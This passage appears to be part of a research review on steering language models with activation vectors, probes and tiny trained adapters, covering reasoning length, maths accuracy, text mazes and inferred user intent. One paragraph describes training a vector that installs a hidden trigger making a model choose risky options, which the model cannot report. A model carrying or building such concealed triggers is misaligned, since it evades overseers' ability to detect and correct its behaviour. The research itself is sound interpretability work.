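The vector seems to work largely by changing the score of the marker that ends the reasoning. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing the marker at each token, so that it reasons for about 1,000 tokens on average. Lowering the marker's score by 0.7 roughly halves that chance, which doubles the average length. A small constant push can therefore control thousands of tokens of reasoning without specifying any of the steps. This effect also doesn't require the model to have planned a particular length. The probe might be detecting the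 problem's difficulty, which would predict the length anyway.

### Predicting a behaviour before it appears

A reasoning model can reach different decisions from the same prompt. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) measured how the probability of a behaviour, such as refusing a request, changes over the course of a response. They cut responses off after each sentence, had the model complete each fragment at least ten times, and used the share of completions that showed the behaviour as its probability at that point.

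Linear probes trained on the fragments predicted which outcome was more likely with 64 to 91 per cent accuracy, depending on the model and behaviour. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour was already in the text, did much worse on early reasoning but caught up towards the end. Kortukov and colleagues call the information used by the first set of probes prediction features and that used by the second detection features. They point out that researchers usually make steering vectors from finished responses, and so from detection features.

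The researchers had the model write ten candidates for each sentence and kept the one that a small nonlinear probe scored highest, or lowest when the aim was to reduce the behaviour. In a Llama model with eight billion parameters, choosing the highest score raised the share of answers that preferred an immediate reward from 46.2 to 88.9 per cent, and choosing the lowest reduced it to 5.1 per cent. They did not add a prediction direction to the activations and compare it with a detection direction, which would be the natural next experiment.

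The new method also kept the text more natural. In that model, it made the text less predictable, a sign of damage, in 1 of 12 tests, compared with 9 of 12 for difference-of-means steering. Its advantage in strength was less consistent. On gpt-oss-20b, adding vectors had a stronger effect on three of the six behaviours and broke almost all the output on the other three. On QwQ-32B, it was usually stronger.

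The comparison changes both the features and the method. Choosing among a model's own sentences would keep the text fluent with almost any probe, so the results do not show that a prediction direction makes a better steering vector. They do suggest that a vector averaged from finished answers may be the wrong one to use before the model's answer is determined.

### A search with backtracking

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) uses a task called ChainSearch, in which each step must fit the ones before it. The model receives six numbers and a target, and combines the numbers two at a time. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50, 75 and a target of 425, the move 6 × 75 = 450 leads to a dead end, and the model has to go back. It can reach the target with 10 × 50 = 500 and then 500 − 75 = 425.

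The researchers trained a model with three million parameters to write out such searches, including the dead ends, and it solved 71 per cent of the problems. They could label each step as well as the final answer, because a program can check after every move whether the target is still reachable.

Linear probes could predict whether an attempt would succeed. When applied late in the attempts, they ranked a random successful one above a random failed one about 94 per cent of the time. The researchers then steered with three kinds of vector: the probe's direction, a difference of means, and a vector trained to make a correct final answer more likely.

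None of the steering methods reliably helped. In tests on 256 problems, steering the attention heads with a difference of means corrected at most five answers and spoiled four that had been correct. The trained vector corrected five and spoiled three. Steering all 22 available heads with the probe's direction corrected three and spoiled seven. At the model's usual success rate, about 74 of the 256 answers would have been wrong without steering, so even the best settings corrected very few of them.

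Nwadike and colleagues also varied how often they steered on 512 problems. They steered once before the first move, before every move, or at further points after each move and each return from a dead end. Steering more often changed more outcomes, but mainly raised the number that got worse. The vectors also changed the length of the searches and how often the model went back.

A likely reason is that the right move depends on the problem. If the target were 450 instead of 425, 6 × 75 would solve the problem in one step. Steering towards "correct" favours neither move unless later layers can determine which one is correct, and steering would add little to a model that could already do this reliably.

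The trained vector was also limited by its training, which raised the probability of a correct final answer after a search the model had already written and so never rewarded better moves in a new search. Vectors trained by reinforcement learning, which does reward new attempts, have improved reasoning in other models. The researchers also tested each steering strength on only 16 problems, so they could have missed a useful one. These results are stronger evidence against a general "correctness" direction than against the existence of any vector that improves a search.

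### From one word to several steps

The successful experiments each set one thing in advance, such as a rhyme, a noun or an amount of reasoning, and the model supplied the steps. For the trip request, this would be like making the email end with "Lisbon". None of the experiments set a sequence in which later steps depend on earlier ones, such as making the hotel search use whatever remains of the budget after the flight.

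A four-line verse with alternating rhymes would be a modest step towards testing a sequence of planned words. A researcher could steer the end of the first line towards one rhyme and the end of the second towards another, then check whether the third and fourth lines end with those rhymes in that order. Swapping the two steering vectors should swap the endings. This would test whether a model can keep two planned words separate and in order, but not whether it can adapt one step to the result of another.

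An experiment on code comes closer to changing several steps. When asked for a program to compute tetrahedral numbers (1, 4, 10, 20 and so on), Gemma 2 2B used the correct formula, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Nainani and colleagues then suppressed features linked to the "2" in that formula, and the model wrote a function that calls itself instead. This small edit changed the whole approach, but the researchers had not specified the new one, and the program failed its tests. In two other programming tasks, suppressing a later token also led to programs that failed. All three edits removed part of a solution without supplying a replacement.

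Some of these features were also probably not part of a plan. In the tetrahedral example, the earliest feature was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the prompt. If "find" came before "tetrahedral number", as it normally would, the model's state at "find" could not contain a plan for this formula, because that state depends only on the text up to that word.

A plan might be easier to control if the network had a separate place for it. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) tested this with a robot model trained to generate an internal plan before it generates movements. With the same tasks and guidance objective, guiding the plan produced the requested kind of behaviour more often than guiding the movements in 38 of 40 object layouts. But this guidance acts on the process that generates the plan rather than adding a fixed vector. The study also measured whether the robot followed the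 requested option, not whether an experimenter could specify a new series of dependent steps.

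## Trained vectors and rank-one adapters

The vectors that failed in ChainSearch came from averages, probes, or searches the model had already written. Training can instead use the model's new attempts, starting with a vector of zeros and adjusting it until the model succeeds more often. Trained vectors and very small adapters are the best evidence that a tiny change can improve multi-step work. Most tests use mathematics problems, where a solution can run to thousands of tokens and a program can check the answer.

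### How reinforcement learning trains a vector

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze all of a model's weights and added one trainable vector to the residual stream after every layer. The model generates several solutions to each problem, a program rewards those that give the correct answer in a box, and training adjusts the vectors based on those rewards. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 such vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or about 131,000 trained numbers alongside eight billion frozen ones. Every token of every problem gets the same vectors.

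Suppose the model writes four solutions to a problem and one is right. A common form of reinforcement learning weights each solution by its reward minus the average reward. If a right solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average is 0.25, so the right solution has a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one has a weight of −0.25. Training then makes the right solution more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning can therefore only build on things the model already does sometimes, whichever part of the model it trains.

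The table shows accuracy in per cent when training and testing used the same set of problems. MATH is harder than GSM8K.

| Model | Test | Untrained | Vectors | Rank-4 adapter | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
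| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The vectors came within seven points of full training in every comparison and beat it in one. Sinii and colleagues conclude that a low-rank adapter closes the remaining gap. The adapter nearly closed it for Qwen2.5-Math, but for Llama 3.1 8B it closed only about 60 per cent of the gap on GSM8K and 40 per cent on MATH.

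The near-zero scores exaggerate how much those models' reasoning could improve. The models were not trained to follow instructions, and they probably often failed to put correct answers in a box. The Instruct model is a fairer test, and on it the vectors matched full training on GSM8K.

A later study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), used six harder mathematics tests. With trained vectors at every layer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.9 per cent, against 43.8 with full training, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 25.8, against 26.4. Without this training, the models scored 14.3 and 11.7 when they picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, and 24.8 and 21.5 when they always took the most probable token. That change in token selection alone produced about a third of Qwen's gain and two-thirds of Llama's.

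Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, extended the result to science, code and instruction following. They trained vectors to imitate a "teacher", a copy of the model already trained with reinforcement learning. One vector per layer recovered over 85 per cent of the teacher's gain on most tasks. The vectors did much worse with teachers trained in other ways, and some runs collapsed.

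The results also depended on the layer. A single vector did badly near the output, where an adapter did well. Letting the vector's strength vary with the token improved the results at all four late layers tested, but adding a constant strength with the same number of trained parameters did not. This fits the key-and-gate example, because a vector added late has few gates after it that could make its effect depend on the text.

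### Rank-one adapters and thirteen numbers

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used supervised learning to train a rank-one adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapter recovered 73 per cent of the gain from full fine-tuning on AIME 2024, 86 per cent on MATH-500 and 90 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. On AIME, the model solved 7 of 30 problems before training, 15 with the adapter and 18 with full fine-tuning.

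The adapter makes a rank-one change to each of 448 weight matrices, so it contains millions of trained numbers in total. The changes to the feed-forward layers mattered most, especially those to the matrices that control the gates. Ward and colleagues also tried steering with the adapter's directions, but the results were inconclusive. Visible effects required more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model's output then tended to contain repeated second-guessing with "Wait". The adapter's benefit may depend on when each direction is active, and a constant push removes that variation.

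Full reinforcement learning also seems to concentrate its useful changes in a small part of each weight matrix's update. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) subtracted the original weights from the trained ones and kept only the strongest rank-one part of each matrix's change, rescaled to the size of the whole change. The resulting models kept about 99 per cent of the trained models' accuracy on average. The share of the improvement they kept is lower, because the original models already had some accuracy. If training raised a score from 60 to 80, for example, 99 per cent of the final accuracy would be 79.2, or 96 per cent of the improvement. The same procedure on a model trained on written solutions kept 2.5 per cent of its accuracy on MATH-500.

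They also trained a small model through self-play on Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which a hand takes at most three actions. The fully trained model won 65 per cent of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and the rank-one version won 62 per cent. During the same training, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 45 to 77 per cent. Playing poker doesn't teach algebra, so the training must have improved something general, perhaps how long the model reasons or how it presents an answer.

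*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest successful module so far, which has 13 trained numbers. They scale fixed, random changes to a model's weight matrices, built from directions already prominent in those matrices. Training these numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 per cent on GSM8K, while supervised learning reached 83. In another set of tests in the paper, the same model scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K before this training, so prompting or scoring may account for part of the rise. The results on five harder tests are more convincing. Their average rose from 30.7 to 41.7 with 13 numbers, compared with 47.9 for full training.

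Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs fewer trained parameters than supervised learning because a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt. Supervised learning also trains the model to reproduce the wording of each solution, most of which is irrelevant to getting the answer right. They think the model already has the knowledge and training changes only its style, for example by making its solutions longer. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

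Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, which is far too little to hold a method for solving word problems, so the method must have been in the frozen weights. This size limit does not rule out specifying a goal with a small module, because "Bob, Lisbon, 600 euros" takes only 22 bytes as plain text and would fit.

### How one word can redirect a solution

Sinii and colleagues trained one vector at a time to find out what trained vectors do. With a vector at only the best layer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached about 40 per cent, close to the 42.9 per cent it reached with vectors at every layer. With a vector at only the last layer, it reached 29.4 per cent, still achieving half of the gain from full training.

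The last-layer vector is the easiest to interpret, because it directly changes the scores of possible next tokens. It raised the score of "To" in Qwen, as in "To solve this problem", and of "Step" in Llama. The same vector was added at every token, but both effects were concentrated on the first word of the answer. A constant increase in a word's score matters mostly where the word is already plausible. Suppose the vector adds 2 to the score of "To", which multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4. At the start of an answer, the probability of "To" might rise from 20 to 65 per cent, while in the middle of a sentence it might rise from 1 in 10,000 to only about 7 in 10,000.

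That one word can change the outcome of the whole solution. Suppose the model solves 60 per cent of problems when it begins with "To" and 20 per cent when it begins in other ways, such as by guessing an answer. If it begins with "To" 20 per cent of the time, its accuracy is

0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 28 per cent

Raising that share to 65 per cent gives

0.65 × 60 + 0.35 × 20 = 46 per cent

With the vector added, the model more often begins in a way that leads to careful work, and each sentence then makes a similar next sentence more likely. The model is no better at any individual step of the mathematics. No layer comes after the vector, so it leaves nothing in the cache for later tokens to use, and its only lasting influence is through the words the model has already written.

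Sinii and colleagues tested this by putting "To" at the start of the untrained Qwen model's answers. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. Starting Llama's answers with "Step" also helped, and it worked better than the vector when Llama always took the most probable token, perhaps because the vector also disturbs later words.

One layer earlier, the vector raised accuracy more. It also favoured "To", but in Qwen it promoted line breaks, the markers that begin code comments, and process words such as "calculations" in place of "solution". These may keep the model from ending its work too soon. Most of the effect passed through the feed-forward part of the last layer. Because attention weights sum to one, adding the same vector to every token also adds a fixed amount to the attention output, whatever the weights are. The vector could therefore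 work with almost no change to the attention weights.

Vectors in the middle layers gave the largest gains, but how they work is less clear. Much of the last-layer vector's effect comes through the opening words, but this does not explain why a vector at layer 16 does so much better.

### Images and video

A solution to a mathematics problem can improve because the model starts it differently, but drawing requested words or objects seems to need a different change for each prompt, so it is a harder test for a constant vector. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) tested constant vectors on diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or video over a series of steps. For each of eight models improved by reinforcement learning, they trained vectors to make the original model imitate the improved one. The vectors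 were the same for every prompt but could differ between layers and between early and late steps.

The table shows what percentage of the improvement the vectors recovered in five of the models. The averaged vectors are the mean difference between the two models' activations.

| What the reward measured | Averaged vectors | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Images people prefer | 61.0 | 90.8 |
| Requested words drawn correctly | 21.5 | 94.4 |
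| Requested objects combined correctly | 12.2 | 95.9 |
| Videos people prefer | 59.3 | 111.9 |
| Visual puzzles solved in video | 60.8 | 89.8 |

Averaged vectors recovered over half of the gain in general preference but little of the gain in drawing words or combining objects. Trained vectors recovered nearly all of both. If an averaged vector fails on a compositional task, that is therefore weak evidence that no fixed vector would work. Many of the failures to meet several requirements at once in text came from averaged vectors.

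The prompt supplied the words and objects, and the vectors changed how the image tokens used it. When the researchers made the image tokens attend to the unsteered text instead, only 20.5 per cent of the vectors' improvement in rendering words remained. In a simplified attention layer, adding the same vector to every text token changes how much attention each image token gives to the text as a whole. If an image token gives the text 20 per cent of its attention and the vector multiplies the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, the share rises to 50 per cent. The same vector may raise another image token's share by less, or lower it, so the effect can vary across the image.

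The original image model could sometimes do these tasks. On object-combination prompts that it had failed from three random starting points, it succeeded from a fourth 14.9 per cent of the time. The vectors recovered 97.7 per cent of the trained model's gain on those prompts. Meral and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly steers a model towards what it can already compute.

Their experiments with new subjects tested this idea harder. They invented six people, taught an image model to draw each one by supervised learning from ten pictures, and trained vectors to imitate the resulting model. The vectors recovered 68 to 83 per cent of the gain in facial similarity, while an adapter with the same number of parameters recovered 81 to 91 per cent. With the vectors, the model got the general appearance right but often drew a different face.

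The researchers read this as a limit of constant vectors, but 68 per cent is also high for a person the model had never seen. The vectors must have supplied some of the content, presumably by combining features the model could already draw, such as hair colour and face shape. This is closer to specifying content than anything in the reinforcement-learning results. The two sets of results also differ in both training method and novelty of content. Ward and colleagues' adapter shows that a small module can learn a good deal from supervised training when the base model already has most of the skill, so novelty may matter more than the method.

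### Facts that the training data only imply

Fine-tuning can teach a language model a fact that no training example states. In one task, the examples give distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, and the model then has to identify the city. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied such tasks on Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They trained a rank-64 adapter at a single layer, which could have added vectors in many different directions. At 40 tokens from related and unrelated texts, the vectors it added lay almost along one line, so it had in effect learned a steering vector.

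Vectors trained from the start worked at least as well as the adapters. For the city task, Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the city's code name, so it attached an existing concept, such as Tokyo, to a new name. A similar vector might attach "Bob" to the role of traveller, but the experimenter would have to choose the token. Subtracting the average activation for the code name from that for the real name gave a vector that also worked in early layers but pointed in a very different direction from the trained one. Separate training runs on the same task also gave different vectors.

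A constant vector can make a model follow a conditional rule that the prompt does not state. In one experiment, researchers trained a vector to make the model choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe options otherwise. They added the vector at the last token before every answer, and the model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. They tentatively suggest that the vector makes this token attend more to the trigger. Without a trigger, the token would have nothing extra to attend to, so attention would act as a gate.

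The model could not report that it had a trigger, and neither could models with adapters. The condition was also easy to detect, because a trigger is visible in the text. For the trip request, a vector trained this way might make the assistant ask before paying when a page contains the words "over budget". But to notice that 380 and 240 euros add up to more than 600, the network would have to do the addition itself.

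Ordinary fine-tuning can also approximate a steering vector. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a steered teacher model wrote number sequences, and student models trained on them shifted in a direction similar to the teacher's vector. The effect was weaker when training could change all the weights. It also occurred with random vectors, so learning a direction does not show that the direction represented a skill or trait the student already had.

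### Whether the skill was already present

Most of these results fit the view that small modules select skills, but the reasoning can become circular. Sinii and colleagues take as a working assumption that a vector can only amplify what a network already contains. Under that assumption, a vector's success implies that the skill was present and its failure implies that the skill was missing, so no result could count against the assumption. "Present" can also mean that the model sometimes succeeds, that it succeeds when given examples, or only that training could build the skill from parts already in the weights.

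*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can perform poorly before training whether a skill is hidden or absent. The paper proposes measuring how much information the model absorbs during training. Before the model trains on each new example, the method records how many bits it needs to encode the correct answer. The method then subtracts the average number of bits that the final model needs on new examples, and adds up the differences.

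Suppose the answers are yes or no. An untrained model that guesses needs 1 bit per answer, and the trained model needs 0.1. The measure adds up the bits above 0.1 over the course of training. If two examples are enough to unlock the skill, the total is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 bits. If the bits per answer fall steadily from 1 to 0.1 over 1,000 examples, the total is about 450. Both models could start with the same accuracy and end with the same accuracy. The measure gives an amount, not a sharp line between eliciting a skill and teaching it, and the amount depends on the training method. Calculating it also requires training on correct answers, so it does not apply directly to training that provides only a reward.

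A researcher could also decide in advance what would count as evidence that a skill is already present, by sampling many answers from the original model and testing it with examples in the prompt. Vectors should then succeed on the skills these tests detect and fail on others. Small models allow a cleaner check because a researcher can leave a skill out of their training, as Petrov and colleagues did with descending order.

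For structured goals, the most useful test would vary how much arbitrary information the vector has to supply. A researcher could invent an office policy that says, for each of ten cities, whether the assistant must email Ann before or after paying. There are 2¹⁰ such policies, and pretraining would not make the right one more likely than the others. The prompt would name the city but not state the policy. If a trained vector produced the right order for all ten cities, with new travellers and differently worded requests, it would have supplied ten bits of the goal. The researcher could then add cities until the vector failed, and repeat the test with an adapter of the same size, to measure how much each can specify.

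## Reading a decision and changing it

In the maze and Sokoban experiments, researchers found where the network represented the agent's target or route and changed it there. Probes can often read what a language model is about to do, which makes the same approach look promising, but in several experiments researchers had trouble changing a model's decision by editing information they could easily read.

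### A grid world in text

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on small mazes written as text. The prompt shows the whole grid, with letters for the agent and the goal. The model reasons in writing and then chooses one of four moves.

The researchers trained probes on the activations just before and just after the reasoning. Each probe received the activations and a square's coordinates and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Using the activations from before the reasoning, a small nonlinear network classified 75.7 per cent of squares correctly on 11 × 11 grids, while a linear probe classified 39.1 per cent correctly. The nonlinear probe's best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were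 off by less than two squares on average, even on larger grids. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes a rough map nonlinearly.

If so, steering should be difficult, because *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that difference-of-means steering fails for concepts that are present but nonlinearly encoded. However, the linear probe would have failed on a linear map too. If the activations stored the agent's position as two numbers, a and b, the probe would have to check that x = a and y = b to tell whether square (x, y) holds the agent. A weighted sum of x, y, a and b cannot do this, because raising x by one changes the sum by the same amount wherever the agent is. A linear probe with separate weights for each square, choosing among all the squares at once, would be a fairer test. Linear probes did about as well as nonlinear ones for the distance to the goal, which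 does not have this problem.

Another probe predicted up to ten moves at once. Before the reasoning, it got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time and the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would get five in a row right 0.1 per cent of the time, a weak baseline because real routes often continue in one direction. After the reasoning, the probe was much better at the next move (66.5 per cent) and worse at sequences of five or more. The activations therefore contain some information about a multi-step plan, but not much that this probe could read.

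To test control, the researchers moved the agent or the goal so that a different move became correct, then patched activations between the two versions. Patching one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 runs, whether they patched the whole grid, only the changed squares, or the tokens just before or after the reasoning. Patching every layer at once changed the move when they patched the grid or the token just before the action. Arghal and colleagues infer that the information is spread across layers. A simpler explanation for some of the failures is that patching only a token after the grid leaves the original grid in the prompt, so the model can still use the old positions when it processes later tokens.

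### Beliefs, values and moves

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed this up by giving the same model a harder task in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. On a fixed 9 × 9 grid, the agent has to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach the goal. They recorded 200 attempts, containing 3,194 decisions in total. Each prompt gives the current grid and says whether the agent has the key, but leaves out earlier moves, so the model has to work out its plan again each time.

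They wanted to know whether bad moves come from misreading the grid or from failing to act on it. One probe estimates where the agent "believes" it is, and a second model infers from the agent's moves how much it values each position. The belief-action gap is then

gap = (highest expected value of any move) − (expected value of the chosen move)

Suppose the probe gives a 70 per cent chance that the agent is at a square where "right" is worth 10 and "up" is worth 4, and a 30 per cent chance that it is at a square where "right" is worth 0 and "up" is worth 8. The expected values are 7 for "right" and 5.2 for "up", so an agent that goes up has a gap of 1.8.

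The average gap fell from 0.467 before the reasoning to 0.268 after it, while the probe's accuracy at finding the agent's exact square fell from 34.8 to 13.1 per cent. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes moves more consistent with the available information without making the agent's estimate of its position more precise. But with four moves to choose from, the model of the agent's values predicted only 29.2 per cent of moves before the reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, so much of the measured gap could come from errors in that model rather than from the agent.

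The most direct evidence comes from the smallest sample, three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall. Each time, gpt-oss-20b correctly answered a separate question about whether that way was blocked. The question may have prompted a check that the model had not made when it chose the move.

### When the choice settles

Okcu and colleagues tracked how choices formed in 1,276 decisions from 95 attempts by cutting the model's reasoning off at up to 80 points per decision and forcing an immediate answer. The probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

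The commitment point is the earliest point after which the preferred move never changes. If the forced answers are left, up, left, left, left, the commitment point is the third answer. The median commitment point was 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, a commitment to a move also appeared in the text, and the forced answer almost always stopped changing before then, by a median of 523 tokens.

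This definition depends on hindsight, so it does not show that the model's choice is fixed from the midpoint. The preferred move changed six times on average before commitment. Even when the eventual move already had a probability above 0.9, the preference still had a 9 per cent chance of changing at least once.

Decisions can also settle at other times. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that can act or abstain. Probes applied three-quarters of the way through the reasoning predicted the decision no better than the text alone. Probes applied at the end predicted it almost perfectly, but they may have been detecting a conclusion the model had just written.

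### Editing the activations and editing the text

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the move by editing the activations at about the last 12 reasoning tokens before the forced answer. They compared this with changing the reasoning text. In one experiment, they added a sentence that ended with "the correct move here is" followed by the model's second choice.

| Change | Answers switched to the intended move (%) |
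|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with the move | 3.6 |
| Add a random direction of equal length | 3.6 |
| Replace a low-dimensional part of the state with that from another decision | 0 |
| Replace the whole state of the 12 tokens, at the best layer | 20.8 |
| Add the sentence when the eventual move has a probability below 0.7 | 100 |
| Add the sentence when the eventual move has a probability of 0.95 or more | 62.5 |

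A neutral sentence of similar form changed the answer in only 9.6 per cent of cases. But the model had to answer straight after the added sentence, so it could just repeat the move named there. With more time to reason, it might have checked the grid and returned to its original answer.

In a second text experiment, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the first 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the reasoning from another. At all three lengths, the move that belonged to the transplanted reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move from the prompt. The result for 10 per cent is surprisingly high, because in ordinary runs the eventual move had a probability of only about 0.35 at that point. The pairs they used may not have been typical.

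Replacing the whole 12-token state changed the answer in 25.0 per cent of cases, usually to the intended move. The state at those tokens therefore carries information about which move to make, and the added direction may have been a poor match for that information. The researchers chose this site because a nonlinear probe there could predict how concentrated the model's probability was on one move. That is different from predicting which move was most probable, so the contrast between reading and control is less direct than it first appears.

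### Why text can outweigh a late edit

The median reasoning text was 1,480 tokens long, so 12 tokens are less than 1 per cent of it, and the answer token can attend to all the rest. Suppose the answer token gives 10 per cent of its attention to the last 12 tokens and 50 per cent to earlier passages that favour "left". Even after a perfect edit of the 12 tokens, the passages favouring "left" still get five times as much attention as the edited tokens.

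Changing the text also changes every layer's activations at those tokens, while a single-layer edit leaves the layers below it unchanged. This is consistent with the patching results of Arghal and colleagues, who found that only patches to all layers worked.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models that issue commands to move files. In the middle layers, much of the effect on the action came from tokens in the earlier history, and patching the directions that probes used to read the files' state had little effect. Different parts of a command also depended on different tokens. Patching the last prompt token changed only the probability of "mv", while patching the command tokens changed only the probability of the file name. Similarly, an edit that makes the travel assistant start a booking might not determine whether it books Lisbon or Oslo, because that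 could depend on a later token.

Steering is sometimes a stronger influence than text. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared two ways of changing whether a model goes back on an answer it has just proposed. Adding a confidence direction at the last token of the proposal worked more reliably than changing how confident the text sounded. This edit came immediately before the decision, which had only two possible outcomes.

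Okcu and colleagues warn that they tried only some layers, directions and kinds of edit, and did not test their method with a direction known to steer this model. Their results therefore do not show that the model ignores the information. Kortukov and colleagues did change some behaviours of gpt-oss-20b with added vectors, so the model can be steered in other ways. Adding one of those vectors at the same 12 tokens would help show whether the edits failed because of the direction or the choice of tokens.

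### Steering towards what the sender wanted

Someone who shares a finished project may want acknowledgment or criticism. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether language models represent this difference and act on it. The messages in each pair ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now," but in one opening the sender expressed pride and in the other the sender asked for blunt comments.

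At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, a linear probe identified the sender's purpose perfectly, even with wordings it had not been trained on. A classifier that used only word counts did no better than chance. Yet when senders wanted acknowledgment, only 65 per cent of the model's replies gave it without adding unsolicited feedback.

Adding a difference of means at layer 24 did not help and tended to produce more feedback. Adding the direction of the probe's own weights at layer 30 raised the figure to 98 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for an explicit instruction in the prompt. Kwon changed both the direction and the layer, and says the experiment did not separate their effects. A later sweep over layers partly separates them, because it seems to have used the probe's direction throughout. Steering at layer 24 gave 67 per cent, almost the same as no steering, and steering at layer 28 gave 100 per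 cent. So the layer mattered, but a difference of means might also have worked at layer 30.

Kwon's main control scored each vector by how many of 24 replies offered feedback when the vector pushed towards criticism, minus how many did when it pushed towards acknowledgment. The real vector scored 14 (17 − 3), narrowly beating 48 random vectors of equal length, none of which scored above 13. None of 12 vectors made from shuffled labels scored above 10. The result was also close on Qwen2.5-7B, where the real vector scored 16, the best random vector 15 and the best shuffled-label vector 9.

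Another control tested whether the vector merely favoured openings such as "Congratulations". On the 7B model, removing the first sentence of each reply left the score unchanged. On the 3B model, the effect faded as replies got longer. With the vector pushing towards acknowledgment, 3 of 24 replies contained feedback when replies were limited to 45 tokens, and 17 of 24 did when the limit was 100.

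The vector also changed replies to messages that asked for criticism. The share of these replies that offered feedback fell from 77 to 7 per cent on one Qwen model, from 80 to 12 per cent on the other, and from 68 to 42 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. Kwon argues that the vector does more than suppress feedback, because it is nearly perpendicular to a direction that separates replies with feedback from those without it. But nearly perpendicular vectors can have the same effect after later layers process them. In the Qwen models at least, the vector made the model respond as though nearly everyone wanted acknowledgment, so it did not make the model better at responding to what each sender wanted.

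### What separates the cases

Acknowledging a project without criticising it involves much the same response for a birdhouse as for a short story. But the correct move in a maze depends on the agent's position. An agent to the left of the goal may have to go right, and one to the right may have to go left. A difference of means for "move towards the goal" would largely cancel out over many positions, like the vector for "one day later" on the circle of weekdays.

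This cannot explain why the edits by Okcu and colleagues failed, because the edits were meant to produce a particular move, and "left" means the same thing everywhere on the grid. Raising the score of "left" enough at the answer token would produce that word. But their edits acted on earlier tokens, which could affect the answer only through attention.

Steering can fail even when there are only two options. Kwon also tested messages whose senders wanted either support or practical help. Probes identified which one the sender wanted with 71 to 86 per cent accuracy, but steering did no better than random vectors.

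Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct wrong answers to medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually got right. None of 29 steering set-ups improved accuracy, although the same code could steer refusal. The direction for these errors overlapped heavily with a general direction for correct answers, and steering along the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. This is a weak example of a readable feature that resists steering, because the probe's accuracy was 71.6 per cent and always guessing the more common class would have scored 66.7 per cent. The correction needed also differs from one problem to the next, as in ChainSearch.

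Timing seems to matter more. Kwon added the vector as the model wrote each token of the reply. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, steered two reasoning models towards or away from calling a tool, while the models read the prompt and while they wrote. They built the vector from activations before the reasoning began, when a probe could already predict the decision well. At the highest strengths, the vector reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and the test. A vector from an unrelated true/false task reversed none.

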